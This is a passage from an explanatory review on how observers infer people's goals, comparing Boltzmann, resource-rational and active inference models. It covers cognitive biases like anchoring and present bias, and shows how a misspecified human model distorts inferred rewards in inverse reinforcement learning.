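In the first experiment, 18 people watched an actor try to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, where each key works only once. One scene resembles the earlier puzzle with the blue gem: an actor that wants a red gem uses its key on the first of two doors, without collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second. The observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. At that moment, the Boltzmann model assigned a lower probability to the red gem and a higher one to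 a yellow gem, which was now the only gem the actor could reach without a key.

The Boltzmann model goes wrong because it assumes that the actor would have foreseen the dead end. Suppose the observer starts out thinking red and yellow are equally likely, and that an actor who wanted yellow would open this door 5 per cent of the time. If every actor who wanted red would foresee the dead end and open the door only 1 per cent of the time, the probability of red falls to 17 per cent once the observer sees the actor open it. If half of the actors who want red instead think only as far as the first door and always open it, the probability of red rises to 91 per cent.

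In the second experiment, 27 people watched an actor stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one scene the actor spelled "paer", and observers realised the word was "pear". The Boltzmann model gave higher probability to words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Alanqary and colleagues compared the full model with the Boltzmann model and with versions of the full model that each left out one kind of mistake. The table shows which model best matched people's judgments of each other's goals.

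| Scenes | Gems and keys | Lettered blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All | Full model (0.87) | Full model (0.86) |
| Confused goal | Not tested | Full model |
| Bad plan | Full model | Other models, slightly |
| Wrong action | Boltzmann model and the version without bad plans, slightly | Other models, slightly |

The Boltzmann model also did well on bad plans in the block experiment. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this was because the actor could correct those mistakes in one or two moves, so they looked like slips. A wasted key is different because the actor can't get it back. To fit the gem scenes, the Boltzmann model needed the noisiest setting the researchers tried, at which an action worth one unit less than another is still 88 per cent as likely to be chosen. An observer therefore learns very little from any single move.

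The researchers fitted and scored all the models on the same judgements, which may have favoured the full model because it has more parameters. But it stayed ahead at nearly all the parameter settings they tried, so its success doesn't depend on careful tuning. A bigger limitation is that they designed the scenes around the three kinds of mistake in their model. The experiments show that people can allow for these mistakes, but not that people expect them more often than other mistakes.

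People could also allow for a mistake without being able to describe it. When asked about a scene that contained a mistake, 81 per cent of people noticed it in the gem experiment and 70 per cent in the block experiment, but only 20 per cent of their descriptions of wrong actions were accurate.

### Shortcuts and other clues

Observers, like actors, have limits, and full inverse planning requires them to consider every plan the actor might have for every possible goal. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, propose that people consider mainly the plans that are easy to predict. In their experiment, 47 people saw part of the route of an actor who was collecting coloured parts to build something and who could choose among several copies of each part. The participants then rated four possible products.

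Full inverse planning favours a product if the moves so far were an efficient way to start building it. The alternative gives extra weight to plans that the actor could finish easily from its present position, even if it got there by a roundabout route. Its predictions correlated 0.92 with the average ratings, compared with 0.77 for full inverse planning. Full inverse planning also did worse when the actor had more parts left to collect, and so more ways to continue.

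The researchers designed the nine puzzles so that the two models would disagree, which makes the gap larger than it would be in everyday scenes. Their version of full inverse planning is also unusual, because its printed formula for the probability of a plan divides by a sum over goals, whereas the standard Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over plans. Ordinary inverse planning may therefore fit people's judgements better than this version, which scored 0.77. Full inverse planning fit some participants better than the shortcut did, so observers probably differ in how many plans they consider.

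How long an actor hesitates is another clue to their goal. The plain Boltzmann formula does not include thinking time, so a pause is informative only to an observer who assumes that thinking takes effort. In the Sokoban study, Zhang and colleagues showed people the same move after a short or a long pause. On maps with one easy goal and one harder one, confidence in the easy goal averaged 0.86 after a short pause and 0.75 after a long one, so the longer pause roughly halved the odds people gave the easy goal. On maps where the two goals called for different moves, the choice of move changed the odds by a factor of about 13.

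The length of the pause made almost no difference (0.58 against 0.56) when people judged whether the actor was choosing between two good paths to a goal. Adding timing to the model improved its match on the maps with an easy goal, but not overall. People also considered how difficult the goals were before they saw any moves, choosing a possible goal over an impossible one 61 per cent of the time. Once they saw an informative move, whether a goal was possible hardly affected their judgement.

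Observers also use what they know about relationships. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, asked people about everyday scenes in which two people do something together, such as sharing a burrito. They treat the pair as a single actor and give each joint action two costs, physical effort and discomfort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^k

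Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and k sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. Suppose k = 1 and biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4. The discomfort is 3 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.25, and 1 for close friends with an intimacy of 0.75. If fetching a knife takes 2 units of effort and removes the risk, the colleagues should fetch it and the friends shouldn't bother. An observer who sees two people sharing bites can therefore conclude that they are close. If the nearest knife is farther away and takes 5 units to fetch, both pairs should share bites, and sharing is weaker evidence of closeness.

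People reasoned this way in six experiments with 1,554 participants. They inferred closeness from risky sharing, but less strongly when the pair badly wanted the food or had no easy alternative. When they knew that a pair had a formal relationship, they took sharing as a sign that the food was very appealing. The model's predictions correlated with these judgements at about 0.99. An inverse planning model without relationships predicted almost the same inferences about how much the pair wanted the food, whether they were colleagues or close friends.

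Those correlations are for averages over many scenes, so they don't show the model's errors on particular scenes. Chen and colleagues also adjusted the reported version after seeing the results, giving more weight to alternatives relevant to the question people were answering. Still, settings fitted to the food scenes predicted judgements about sharing beds, towels and secrets almost as well as settings fitted to those judgements. The improvement came from a better account of the actions' costs, and the inference still worked by reversing a model of planning. An observer who leaves out an important cost will misread people even with a good model of how they plan.

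### Active inference as a model of the observer

An observer can infer an actor's goals with active inference by using Bayes' rule to estimate the actor's prior preferences. But work on active inference observers has focused on predicting the actions of agents whose goals are already known.

In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built an agent that keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to another agent, so it can represent the other agent as mistaken about the world. Before each move, it predicts the other agent's action by calculating expected free energy from that agent's point of view. It then works out how that action would change the world, scores its own options, and predicts what each agent would observe next.

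The simulations used a three-by-three grid. In one, two agents in opposite corners wanted to swap places, and the shortest route for both was through the centre. Agents that treated each other's moves as random collided there and got stuck. When one agent could predict the other, it went round the edge and both reached their goals. In another simulation, both agents knew of the same apple. The one that could predict its competitor looked elsewhere, and both got an apple.

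Pitliya and colleagues present their simulations as demonstrations and leave statistical tests for later work. The simulations show that it helps to predict what others will do, but not that expected free energy is the best way to predict this. An observer using the Boltzmann formula would also expect the other agent to head straight for its goal. The agents knew each other's goals from the start, so the simulations didn't test goal inference.

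Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, add a weight, w, for how much an agent cares about the other's outcomes:

G_social = (1 − w) × G_self + w × G_other

The test used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent's score for each choice is a weighted average of the two players' points, with weight w on its partner's and 1 − w on its own. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5(1 − w), so cooperating is better when w is above 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating scores 5w and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better when w is above 0.2.

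The simulations followed this arithmetic closely. Two agents with the same w cooperated with each other in 53 per cent of rounds at w = 0.4 and 99 per cent at w = 0.7. An agent with w = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner and lost almost 5 points a round to it. Learning to predict the partner made no difference to agents with w = 0, which never cooperated with each other, so understanding what someone wants is separate from caring whether they get it.

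These agents come closer to goal inference, because they use their partner's past moves to estimate its empathy weight, its precision, and its tendencies to cooperate and reciprocate. But Albarracin and colleagues calculate G_self and G_other directly as negative expected points. Apart from a bonus for learning about the partner's empathy, the agents therefore follow the Boltzmann formula with a reward that includes the other player's points. Any Boltzmann-rational agent with the same reward would have the same thresholds.

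Neither study compares its agents with human observers, and there seems to be no published test of active inference against people's judgements of goals. A simple test based on the bakery example would be to ask people how likely it is that a walker who passes the noticeboard is going to the market, both when there are two stalls and when there are eight, any of which could be the open one. With two stalls, the probability is 64 per cent under the Boltzmann formula and 57 per cent under active inference. With eight, the notice is more useful to someone going to the market, so we can assume they take that route 99 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, someone buying bread still takes it half the time, and the market's probability rises to 66 per cent. Under active inference, the notice is worth ln 8 nats to the bread-buyer, who takes that route 89 per cent of the time, and the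 market's probability falls to 53 per cent.

### Why matching observers is not evidence about actors

An observer's conclusion depends only on how the likelihoods of different goals compare, so different assumptions about human behaviour can lead to the same judgement. Suppose one observer thinks that market-goers take the noticeboard route 90 per cent of the time and bread-buyers 50 per cent, while another thinks the figures are 36 and 20 per cent. If they see the walker pass the noticeboard, both give the market a probability of 64 per cent. If the walker takes the plain route, the first gives it 17 per cent and the second 44 per cent, so a researcher who showed them both walks could tell their assumptions apart. But this would reveal only what the observers expect of walkers, and the researcher would have to count walkers to find out what they actually do.

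The dots followed the same paths in both maze experiments, but the best value of β for the changing-goal model fell from 2 in the first to 0.5 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that judging goals afterwards was harder, and that the new instructions, which mentioned scientists' uncertainty about how the dots chose where to go, made people expect more noise. Since the dots' behaviour hadn't changed, β must have been measuring something about the observers.

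Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison in the Sokoban study by also calculating likelihoods from the moves that participants had made themselves. These matched people's judgements no better than the likelihoods from the planning program. If observers simply expected others to act as they did themselves, the likelihoods from participants' own moves should have matched better.

Onlookers' expectations still partly match how people act. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) compared two models of how 200 people inferred an actor's goals, one assuming that the actor behaves optimally and the other using a model of human behaviour. The second model matched the inferences better, although people were generally poor at working out the true goals.

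To measure how accurately onlookers judge real people's goals, researchers need recordings of people whose goals they already know. Alanqary and colleagues paid participants for naming the right goal, but the actors were computer figures following paths that the researchers had designed. Even in the Sokoban study, the researchers chose the moves that participants judged.

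## Which human biases does each model explain?

To allow for people's mistakes, an observer has to know which ones they make. Unlike random slips, which go in all directions, a bias consistently shifts judgments in one direction, as when people guess too close to a number they have just heard. A model explains a bias if it predicts the bias from assumptions made for other reasons, and if the parameters fitted to one experiment also predict another. Adding a parameter to match the bias only redescribes it.

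### Why noise alone does not produce a bias

Suppose someone's best estimate is 30, and they can answer 20, 30 or 40, losing one unit of value for every 10 points of error. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that they will answer 30 on 58 per cent of occasions, and 20 and 40 on 21 per cent each. Their average answer is 30 for every value of β.

Noise can shift the average answer when there is more room to err in one direction. Someone who thinks the answer is 1 per cent can err much further upwards than downwards. But this would shift everyone with the same knowledge by the same amount, so it cannot explain why two groups give different answers after hearing different numbers. Noise also never makes people choose the worse of two options more than half the time. To produce either effect, the modeller has to change the values assigned to the options, for example by adding a reward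 for staying close to the number people heard.

### Anchoring as stopping early

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. They then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw higher numbers gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from the number (the anchor) and adjust too little.

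Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argues that stopping early can be the best use of a person's time. In this model, the person starts at the anchor and repeatedly imagines a small change, equally likely to be up or down. If the new value seems more plausible, they accept it. If it seems less plausible, they accept it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the old value. With enough steps the anchor stops mattering. If each step leaves a fraction r of the remaining distance, the average estimate after t steps is roughly

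x + (a − x) × r^t

where a is the anchor and x is the value the person would reach with unlimited time. The best number of steps minimises the expected error plus the cost of the time spent.

For example, suppose the anchor is 65, x is 25, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and a step costs as much as one point of error. The first step brings the estimate four points closer, but the fifteenth would bring it only 0.9 points closer. The person should therefore stop after 14 steps and answer 34. If errors mattered twice as much, they should take 20 steps and answer 30. (In the full model, people settle on a number of steps that works well on average, since they don't know how far off they are.)

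Lieder first fitted the model to a 1995 experiment in which Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 15 questions with either a high or a low anchor. On average, estimates made after high and low anchors differed by 48 per cent of the distance between the anchors, and the model gave 53 per cent. This is a weak test because Lieder chose the step size and the cost of time to fit these results. The model also partly predicted which questions would show the most anchoring (a correlation of 0.62), using separate measurements of how uncertain people were about each answer.

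With the same parameters, the model then predicted the results of another experiment. An experimenter added 400 to the last three digits of each student's phone number, asked whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year, and then asked for the date. The model correctly predicted that estimates would rise steadily with the anchor, though its prediction for the highest anchor was too high. This meets the standard for an explanation, but any theory in which people adjust by a fixed fraction would also predict a steady rise.

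The explanation of distraction is less convincing. People who had to remember eight letters adjusted 72 per cent of the way to the right answer, compared with 101 per cent for people who didn't. The model predicts the direction of this effect if distraction makes thinking more costly. To match its size, Lieder fitted a separate cost for each group, and the cost for distracted people was about 1,500 times as high. That seems too large a difference for remembering eight letters to cause.

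*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested the main prediction directly by varying the penalties for time and error. People saw ten earlier departure times and then predicted when a commuter would catch a bus. Depending on the round, they lost points for each second they took, for the size of their error, for both or for neither. In the first experiment people came up with their own anchor, and in the second a question supplied one. The table shows how far they adjusted towards the actual departure time, as a percentage of its distance from the anchor.

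| Condition | Own starting point (24 people) | Supplied anchor (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| Penalty for errors | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| Penalty for time | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| Both penalties | 42.5 | 32.0 |

People adjusted more when the penalty for errors was high and less when the penalty for taking time was high, as the model predicts. The percentages do not show how much more people should have adjusted, because the delays were random and even a perfect forecaster would guess too high for short delays and too low for long ones. In the second experiment, people predicted an average delay of 12.1 minutes after a high anchor and 10.0 minutes after a low one, which is clearer evidence of anchoring.

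The theory also fits the data imperfectly. When only time was costly, the best strategy was to click anywhere at once, yet people's answers still followed the bus's actual departure time to some extent. Lieder and colleagues add that, with only two levels of each cost, people may have been switching between quick and careful ways of thinking instead of fine-tuning the number of steps.

Active inference can produce anchoring in two ways. A person might treat the anchor as evidence, though this requires a mistaken generative model if they saw it come from spinning a wheel. If they trusted the anchor as much as their own knowledge, they would answer halfway between the two, but the modeller has to fit that level of trust. Or they might start at the anchor and reduce free energy in steps, stopping early. Lieder notes that many step-by-step methods of inference have diminishing returns, including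 ones closely related to active inference. But active inference has no penalty for thinking longer, so it doesn't explain why the person would stop early.

### Extreme outcomes as efficient sampling

Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people overestimated how often dramatic causes of death occur. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2016) link this kind of error to decisions in *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, citing a survey in which 38 per cent of Americans said the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made them less likely to travel overseas.

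One resource-rational account is that people evaluate an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. Suppose a trip is worth 1 unit 99 per cent of the time and −100 units otherwise, for an average of −0.01. Someone who imagines five outcomes, sampled with their true probabilities, and averages them will miss the disaster 95 per cent of the time and value the trip at 1. The rest of the time, they will value it at about −19 or lower. These estimates are right on average, but they vary widely, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so any one of them is a poor guide.

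Statisticians reduce this scatter with importance sampling. The person imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability times how extreme it is, then gives less weight to those that come to mind too often. In the example, the products are 0.99 × 1 and 0.01 × 100, which are almost equal, so the disaster comes to mind about half the time. That is roughly 50 times as often as it happens, so each time it comes to mind it counts for a fiftieth as much. The estimates are still right on average, and their standard deviation falls to 0.9.

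Oversampling extreme outcomes makes people imagine them more often than they happen, but it doesn't have to distort decisions. People will overestimate how common disasters are if they judge frequency by how easily they can imagine one. If they correct for the oversampling imperfectly, it will also distort their decisions. For example, a common statistical shortcut rescales the weights of the imagined outcomes to add up to one. With this shortcut, someone who imagines a single outcome values the trip at about −50 on average, and someone who imagines five outcomes values it at about −3.6. In this example the shortcut also makes the estimates vary more than plain sampling does, so oversampling extremes is only efficient if people correct for it well enough.

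*Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) reports that a resource-rational model reproduces biases in frequency judgements, memory and choices between gambles. One assumption accounts for the biases in all three areas, which counts in the theory's favour. The theory also predicts that people will over-represent extreme events less when they have time to imagine more outcomes.

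There is separate evidence that people imagine very few outcomes, though not that they oversample extreme ones. When one of two options pays off more often, people tend to choose each about as often as it pays, instead of always choosing the better one. Lieder and Griffiths describe an analysis by Vul and colleagues in which this happens because people imagine one outcome per choice. Imagining one outcome is best if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining it. The best number rises with the stakes, and people do choose the better option more consistently when more money is involved.

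The Boltzmann formula weights a 1 per cent risk correctly. When nothing is hidden, active inference makes a trip with that risk slightly more attractive than a certain outcome of equal value, because the uncertainty about how the trip will end adds 0.056 nats to its value. That might help explain why people buy lottery tickets, but not why they fear flying. A modeller could assume that the person believes disasters are common, but this only restates the bias.

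The two resource-rational accounts also rely on different mental operations. An anchored person moves a single estimate in small steps, while a person imagining a disaster draws separate outcomes and reweights them. In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis objects that models like these can justify a bias without explaining how people come to have it. A fuller account would explain why people use one procedure for estimates and another for risks.

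### Habit

Of the three models, only the plain Boltzmann formula does not account for habit. Resource rationality predicts that people rely more on habit when time is short, and this prediction has some support. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2016 experiment by Keramati and colleagues in which people adjusted their mix of planning and habit to the time available.

A default policy or habit term fitted to a person's choices only redescribes their habit. It starts to explain something if the modeller estimates it once and keeps it fixed while the stakes change. In the earlier example, a walker took the plain route three times as often as the noticeboard route on other errands, and so took the noticeboard route to the market only 75 per cent of the time. If the stakes double, the resource-rational model with a penalty for departing from habit predicts 96 per cent. A Boltzmann model with a lower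 β can also fit the original 75 per cent, but it predicts 90 per cent when the stakes double. Active inference also predicts 96 per cent if doubling the stakes doubles the difference in G.

### Present bias

People often plan to resist temptation later and then give in when the time comes. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked employees to choose a snack to receive in a week, and let them choose again just before they received it. The employees chose unhealthy snacks more often the second time.

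An ordinary discount factor makes people impatient but doesn't produce this reversal. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 units when eaten, fruit is worth 14 units a day after it is eaten, and each day's delay reduces value by a tenth. Today, the fruit is worth 12.6 units and the chocolate 10. A week earlier, both values are smaller by the same proportion, so the fruit is still better. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that people choose fruit 78 per cent of the time for next week and 93 per cent of the time for today, because noise changes fewer choices when the difference in value is larger. In the experiment, however, people chose fruit more often for next week than for today.

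Economists usually represent present bias by reducing the value of all later rewards. If the person multiplies those rewards by 0.7, they choose fruit 70 per cent of the time for next week but only 24 per cent for today. This matches present bias, but the 0.7 is a parameter added to produce it.

The other two models don't predict the reversal without extra assumptions either. Lieder and Griffiths mention work that explains occasional lapses of self-control by how people divide decisions between habit and deliberation. That would account for lapses when someone is tired or busy, but not for a difference between today's snack and next week's when both choices allow the same time for thought. In active inference, a modeller could make the preference for chocolate sharper when it is within reach, but this again assumes the bias instead of explaining it. Short-sighted planning doesn't explain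 the reversal, because it would leave out the benefits of next week's fruit before it left out those of today's.

### Forgetting and other mistaken beliefs

Someone looking for a lost phone may search the same drawer twice because they have forgotten the first search. *More Than Irrational* models this kind of error with a simulated agent that starts in a corridor. The agent can look into a room to see an object, such as a ball, and then has to go to the end of the corridor that has the matching object. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing from memory. The agent works out its beliefs from what it still remembers by Bayes' rule, and chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, using the values those beliefs imply.

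Because the agent learns to act well with its own poor memory, changing θ changes its whole strategy:

| Chance of forgetting a sighting at each step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks once and goes straight to the right place |
| 0.4 | Keeps looking for longer before it leaves |
| 0.7 | Leaves, forgets, and goes back to check |
| 1 | Guesses without looking |

The extra looking makes sense because, with θ = 0.4, the chance of remembering a single sighting for five steps is 8 per cent, while the chance of remembering at least one of five sightings for that long is 33 per cent. An observer who assumed perfect memory would see the return trip as a series of unrelated mistakes.

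Explaining several kinds of behaviour with a single parameter is promising, but the results come only from simulations. The best model in Hakimi and colleagues' psychiatric study included forgetting, which is some evidence that it occurs in people. A stronger test would measure each person's memory in a separate task and use the result to predict when they go back to check.

Pessimism about untried options in the same model shows how a mistaken prior can produce a lasting bias in active inference. Suppose someone's current option gives a reward 40 per cent of the time, and they believe an untried one does so 20 per cent of the time when the true figure is 70. If curiosity has little influence on them, they will rarely try the new option and so rarely have a chance to correct their belief. Low precision makes choices more random but doesn't favour any option, so it produces a bias only in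 combination with a habit or a mistaken belief.

These parameters were estimated from the same choices they describe, so they measure people's biases without yet explaining them. By contrast, the agents in *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) have not yet been fitted to people, as the researchers acknowledge. These active inference agents estimate the average height of two bars in a chart. One judges quickly and is drawn to the marks on the axis, while the other reads each bar in turn and may forget the first. The researchers built in both weaknesses by hand.

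### Updating in the wrong direction

Limited thinking can explain why people change their minds too little, but some people seem to change them in the wrong direction. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Mandelbaum, Won, Gross and Firestone use two such cases to challenge resource rationality.

The first is belief polarisation. In a 1975 experiment, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a made-up news report saying that newly discovered letters proved the Bible was a fraud. Among those who believed the report, faith grew stronger. Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers have already published rational models of polarisation. These models usually assume that people have a reason to discount the evidence. For example, a believer who is 80 per cent sure of their religion might think critics are three times as likely to produce such a report if the religion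 is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the report would then raise their belief to 92 per cent. As the commentary points out, this kind of explanation doesn't work for people who accepted that the report was accurate.

The second case is the size–weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. In an extreme version, people lift a 250-gram box alone and then together with two 30-gram boxes of the same size, and say the single box feels heavier than the three together.

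Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people estimate volume and density separately, pull both estimates towards typical values, and multiply them. Suppose that each box has a volume of 1 unit, the typical volume is 2 units, and the typical density is 175 grams per unit. If people move their volume estimates halfway towards the typical value and their density estimates a quarter of the way, the single box seems to weigh 347 grams and the three together seem to weigh 303. If they move both estimates halfway, the single box seems to weigh 319 grams and the three together 348, so the illusion disappears. The explanation therefore depends on how much people rely on each prior, which someone would have to measure in another task. It also involves no limit on thinking, so even if it is right, it supports Bayesian models of perception in general more than resource rationality. Active inference could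 use the same explanation. Its approximately Bayesian updating also faces the same difficulty with belief polarisation.

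## What goes wrong with inferred goals when the model of the person is wrong?

In the bakery example so far, the observer has used the walker's route to guess their destination. Now suppose the observer knows the walker is buying bread, watches them make many trips, and wants to know which route they prefer. If the observer assumes the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the difference in reward between the two routes is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other.

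The curious walker takes the noticeboard route two-thirds of the time. The walker with a three-to-one habit, who isn't curious, takes the plain route three-quarters of the time. Measuring each route against the other, the observer infers

reward of the noticeboard route for the curious walker = ln((2/3) / (1/3)) = ln 2 = 0.69

reward of the plain route for the habitual walker = ln((3/4) / (1/4)) = ln 3 = 1.10

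In fact, neither walker prefers one street to the other. Watching more trips only makes the observer more confident of a preference that neither has.

A navigation app that used these rewards, with each unit worth one minute of walking, would send the curious walker up to 41 seconds out of their way to pass the noticeboard, even when they had already read it. It would also keep the habitual walker on the plain route when roadworks made that route a minute slower.

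An observer who assumes active inference makes the opposite mistake. Suppose a walker has no interest in the notice but values the trees on the noticeboard street at ln 2. With β = 1, this walker also takes the noticeboard route two-thirds of the time. If γ = 1, the observer expects the same split from a curious person who likes both streets equally, and so infers no preference. An app using this inference might tell the walker which stall is open and send them down the other street, which has no trees. If a walker with no curiosity takes each route half the time, the same observer infers that they value the noticeboard route ln 2 less than the other.

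In each case, the wrong model fits the observed trips perfectly, and its predictions fail only when something changes. Once the walkers have read the notice, the curious one takes that route half the time, while the one who likes the trees still takes it two-thirds of the time. If β doubles because people have longer to think, someone who really prefers the plain route by ln 3 takes it 90 per cent of the time, but the habitual walker still takes it 75 per cent of the time.

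### Known biases and wrong guesses

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to measure this kind of damage, because nobody can give a real person a chosen bias or check an inferred reward against what that person wants. The simulated actors departed from perfect planning in eight ways, including random noise, optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness. An observer then inferred their rewards by Bayes' rule.

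When the observer knew the actor's exact bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias, each at its most informative strength, made inference more accurate than it was for a perfect planner. Many other strengths made inference worse.

Flawed planning can help reveal a person's goals, because a perfect planner often does the same thing whatever they want. In one grid of ice and holes, a far-sighted actor always walks round a hole to the larger of two rewards, so its path doesn't show whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. An actor that looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward whenever that reward is worth something.

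The same thing happened with a simulated driver who had one of four sets of preferences. The observer gave the true preferences a geometric mean probability of 25 per cent when the driver planned seven steps ahead, which is no better than guessing, and 50 per cent when the driver planned three steps ahead. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, while the others merged normally.

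Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed the observer's inferences far more than the person's biases themselves did. The observer could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

Suppose a shopper values a loaf at 4 units and a bun at 1, but never thinks beyond the nearest shop, which sells only buns. An observer knows the loaf's value but thinks the bun is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 units to the shopper. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the shopper would buy the bun 5 per cent of the time if it were worth 1 unit and 50 per cent of the time if it were worth 4. Seeing one purchase therefore lowers the probability the observer gives to the true value from 50 to 9 per cent, and a second lowers it to less than 1 per cent. An observer who knew about the short-sightedness would have stayed at 50 per cent, because the shopper buys the bun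 whichever value is true.

The observer does not have to know the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann choice. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, such as a steep discount for a short planning horizon, also often worked much better. But each simulated actor had only one kind of bias, while real people have several at once.

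### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the goal?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred goal. In their example, a person picks a point on a line from 0 to 1. The model expects people with one goal to lean towards 0 and people with another to lean towards 1. This person has the first goal but is also strongly drawn to a very short interval next to 1. If the interval is short enough, the model is still almost exactly right about their behaviour overall. But if the observer sees only one choice and it falls in that interval, the observer infers the opposite goal.

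It is provably possible to construct such a bias for any set of observed actions, as long as the actions vary continuously. The squared error in the inferred reward is then more than half the largest squared difference between any two rewards under consideration, so it can be arbitrarily large if the range of rewards is unbounded. However, the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer sees, and there is no reason to expect real biases to do that.

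Their second result is more encouraging. Under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another. In the bakery example, the curious walker takes the noticeboard route 67 per cent of the time and the Boltzmann formula predicts 50 per cent, so the divergence is 0.057 nats. If the observer considers only rewards between −1 and 1, c is 0.13 and the limit on the squared error is 0.86. The actual squared error is (ln 2)², or 0.48.

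The limit applies to the squared error, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only 29 per cent. The result also requires that a single reward fits the data best, and that an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises does not become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple example that violates the second condition, a grid in which going up is best when a reward is small or large, but not in between.

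For particular biases, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. The paper also derives a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 for the person and 0.99 for the model, that limit is 200 nats, thousands of times the divergence in the bakery example.

In their simulations, errors were much smaller than these limits allow, and the inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the model of the person improved. They also tested this on data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play was wrong about where they were trying to land. The observer's estimate improved as the researchers blended more of the players'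 real habits into its model.

That result follows partly from the experiment's design. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the ten players, used it in place of them, and then moved the observer's model step by step towards the same network. A psychologist who improves a model of people has no such target, and may correct one error while making another worse. The goal was also a single number, the position of the landing pad.

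### Errors that do no harm

An inferred reward can be wrong without changing any decision. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask whether a machine would make the same decisions with the inferred reward as with the true one. Their stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, while the looser one requires them only to agree on which policies are best.

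If the observer uses the Boltzmann formula, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards and so preserves the full ranking. No other kind of error in the model is sure to preserve it.

By the looser standard, a person can depart from the formula in almost any way, provided that the best action in each situation is the most likely one. Take the person going to the market who has a habit of using the plain route. With time to think, they take the noticeboard route 75 per cent of the time. An observer who ignores the habit infers that this route is worth 1.10 more than the other, when it is worth 2.2 more, but still identifies the better route. With no time to think, they take it only 25 per cent of the time, and the observer concludes that the plain route is better. The Boltzmann formula is much safer here than assuming that people always choose the best action, which leaves no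 room for harmless error.

Errors about the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose the observer thinks that each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. In the observer's model, a reward of 9 for entering a square and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later have no effect on behaviour, because the penalty is worth 9 when the person enters. The observer therefore can't tell whether the person has both rewards or neither. If the true reduction is only a twentieth, the pair is worth 9 − 9.5 = −0.5. If the two rewards are a hundred times larger, they still cancel in the observer's model, but their true value is −50, which could outweigh everything else the person wants.

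An observer's errors about how the world works have a similar effect. In the earlier example, a tram stops at random on the east or west side of a square. If the observer thinks each side is equally likely, a reward of 1,000 for the east side and a penalty of 1,000 for the west side cancel out. If the tram really stops on the east side 51 per cent of the time, they average out to a reward of 20.

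*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an error in the discount factor or in the model of the world, however small, can put the inferred reward far from the true one. The distance can be about 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

These are worst cases, and one bad pair of rewards is enough to produce them. An observer whose prior makes huge, cancelling rewards improbable will usually avoid them. Skalse and Abate note, for example, that a wrong discount factor does no harm if the person cares about only a single transition from one state to another. Restricting the possible rewards in this way is safe only if the person's true reward satisfies the restriction.

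They also prove that a small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. With β = 1, a person who values one route 0.01 more than another takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person who values it 0.01 less takes it 49.75 per cent of the time, so a change of half a percentage point is enough. Their measure counts this reversal as the largest possible error because it ignores how strong the preference is, even though a machine that picked the wrong route would leave the person only 0.01 worse off.

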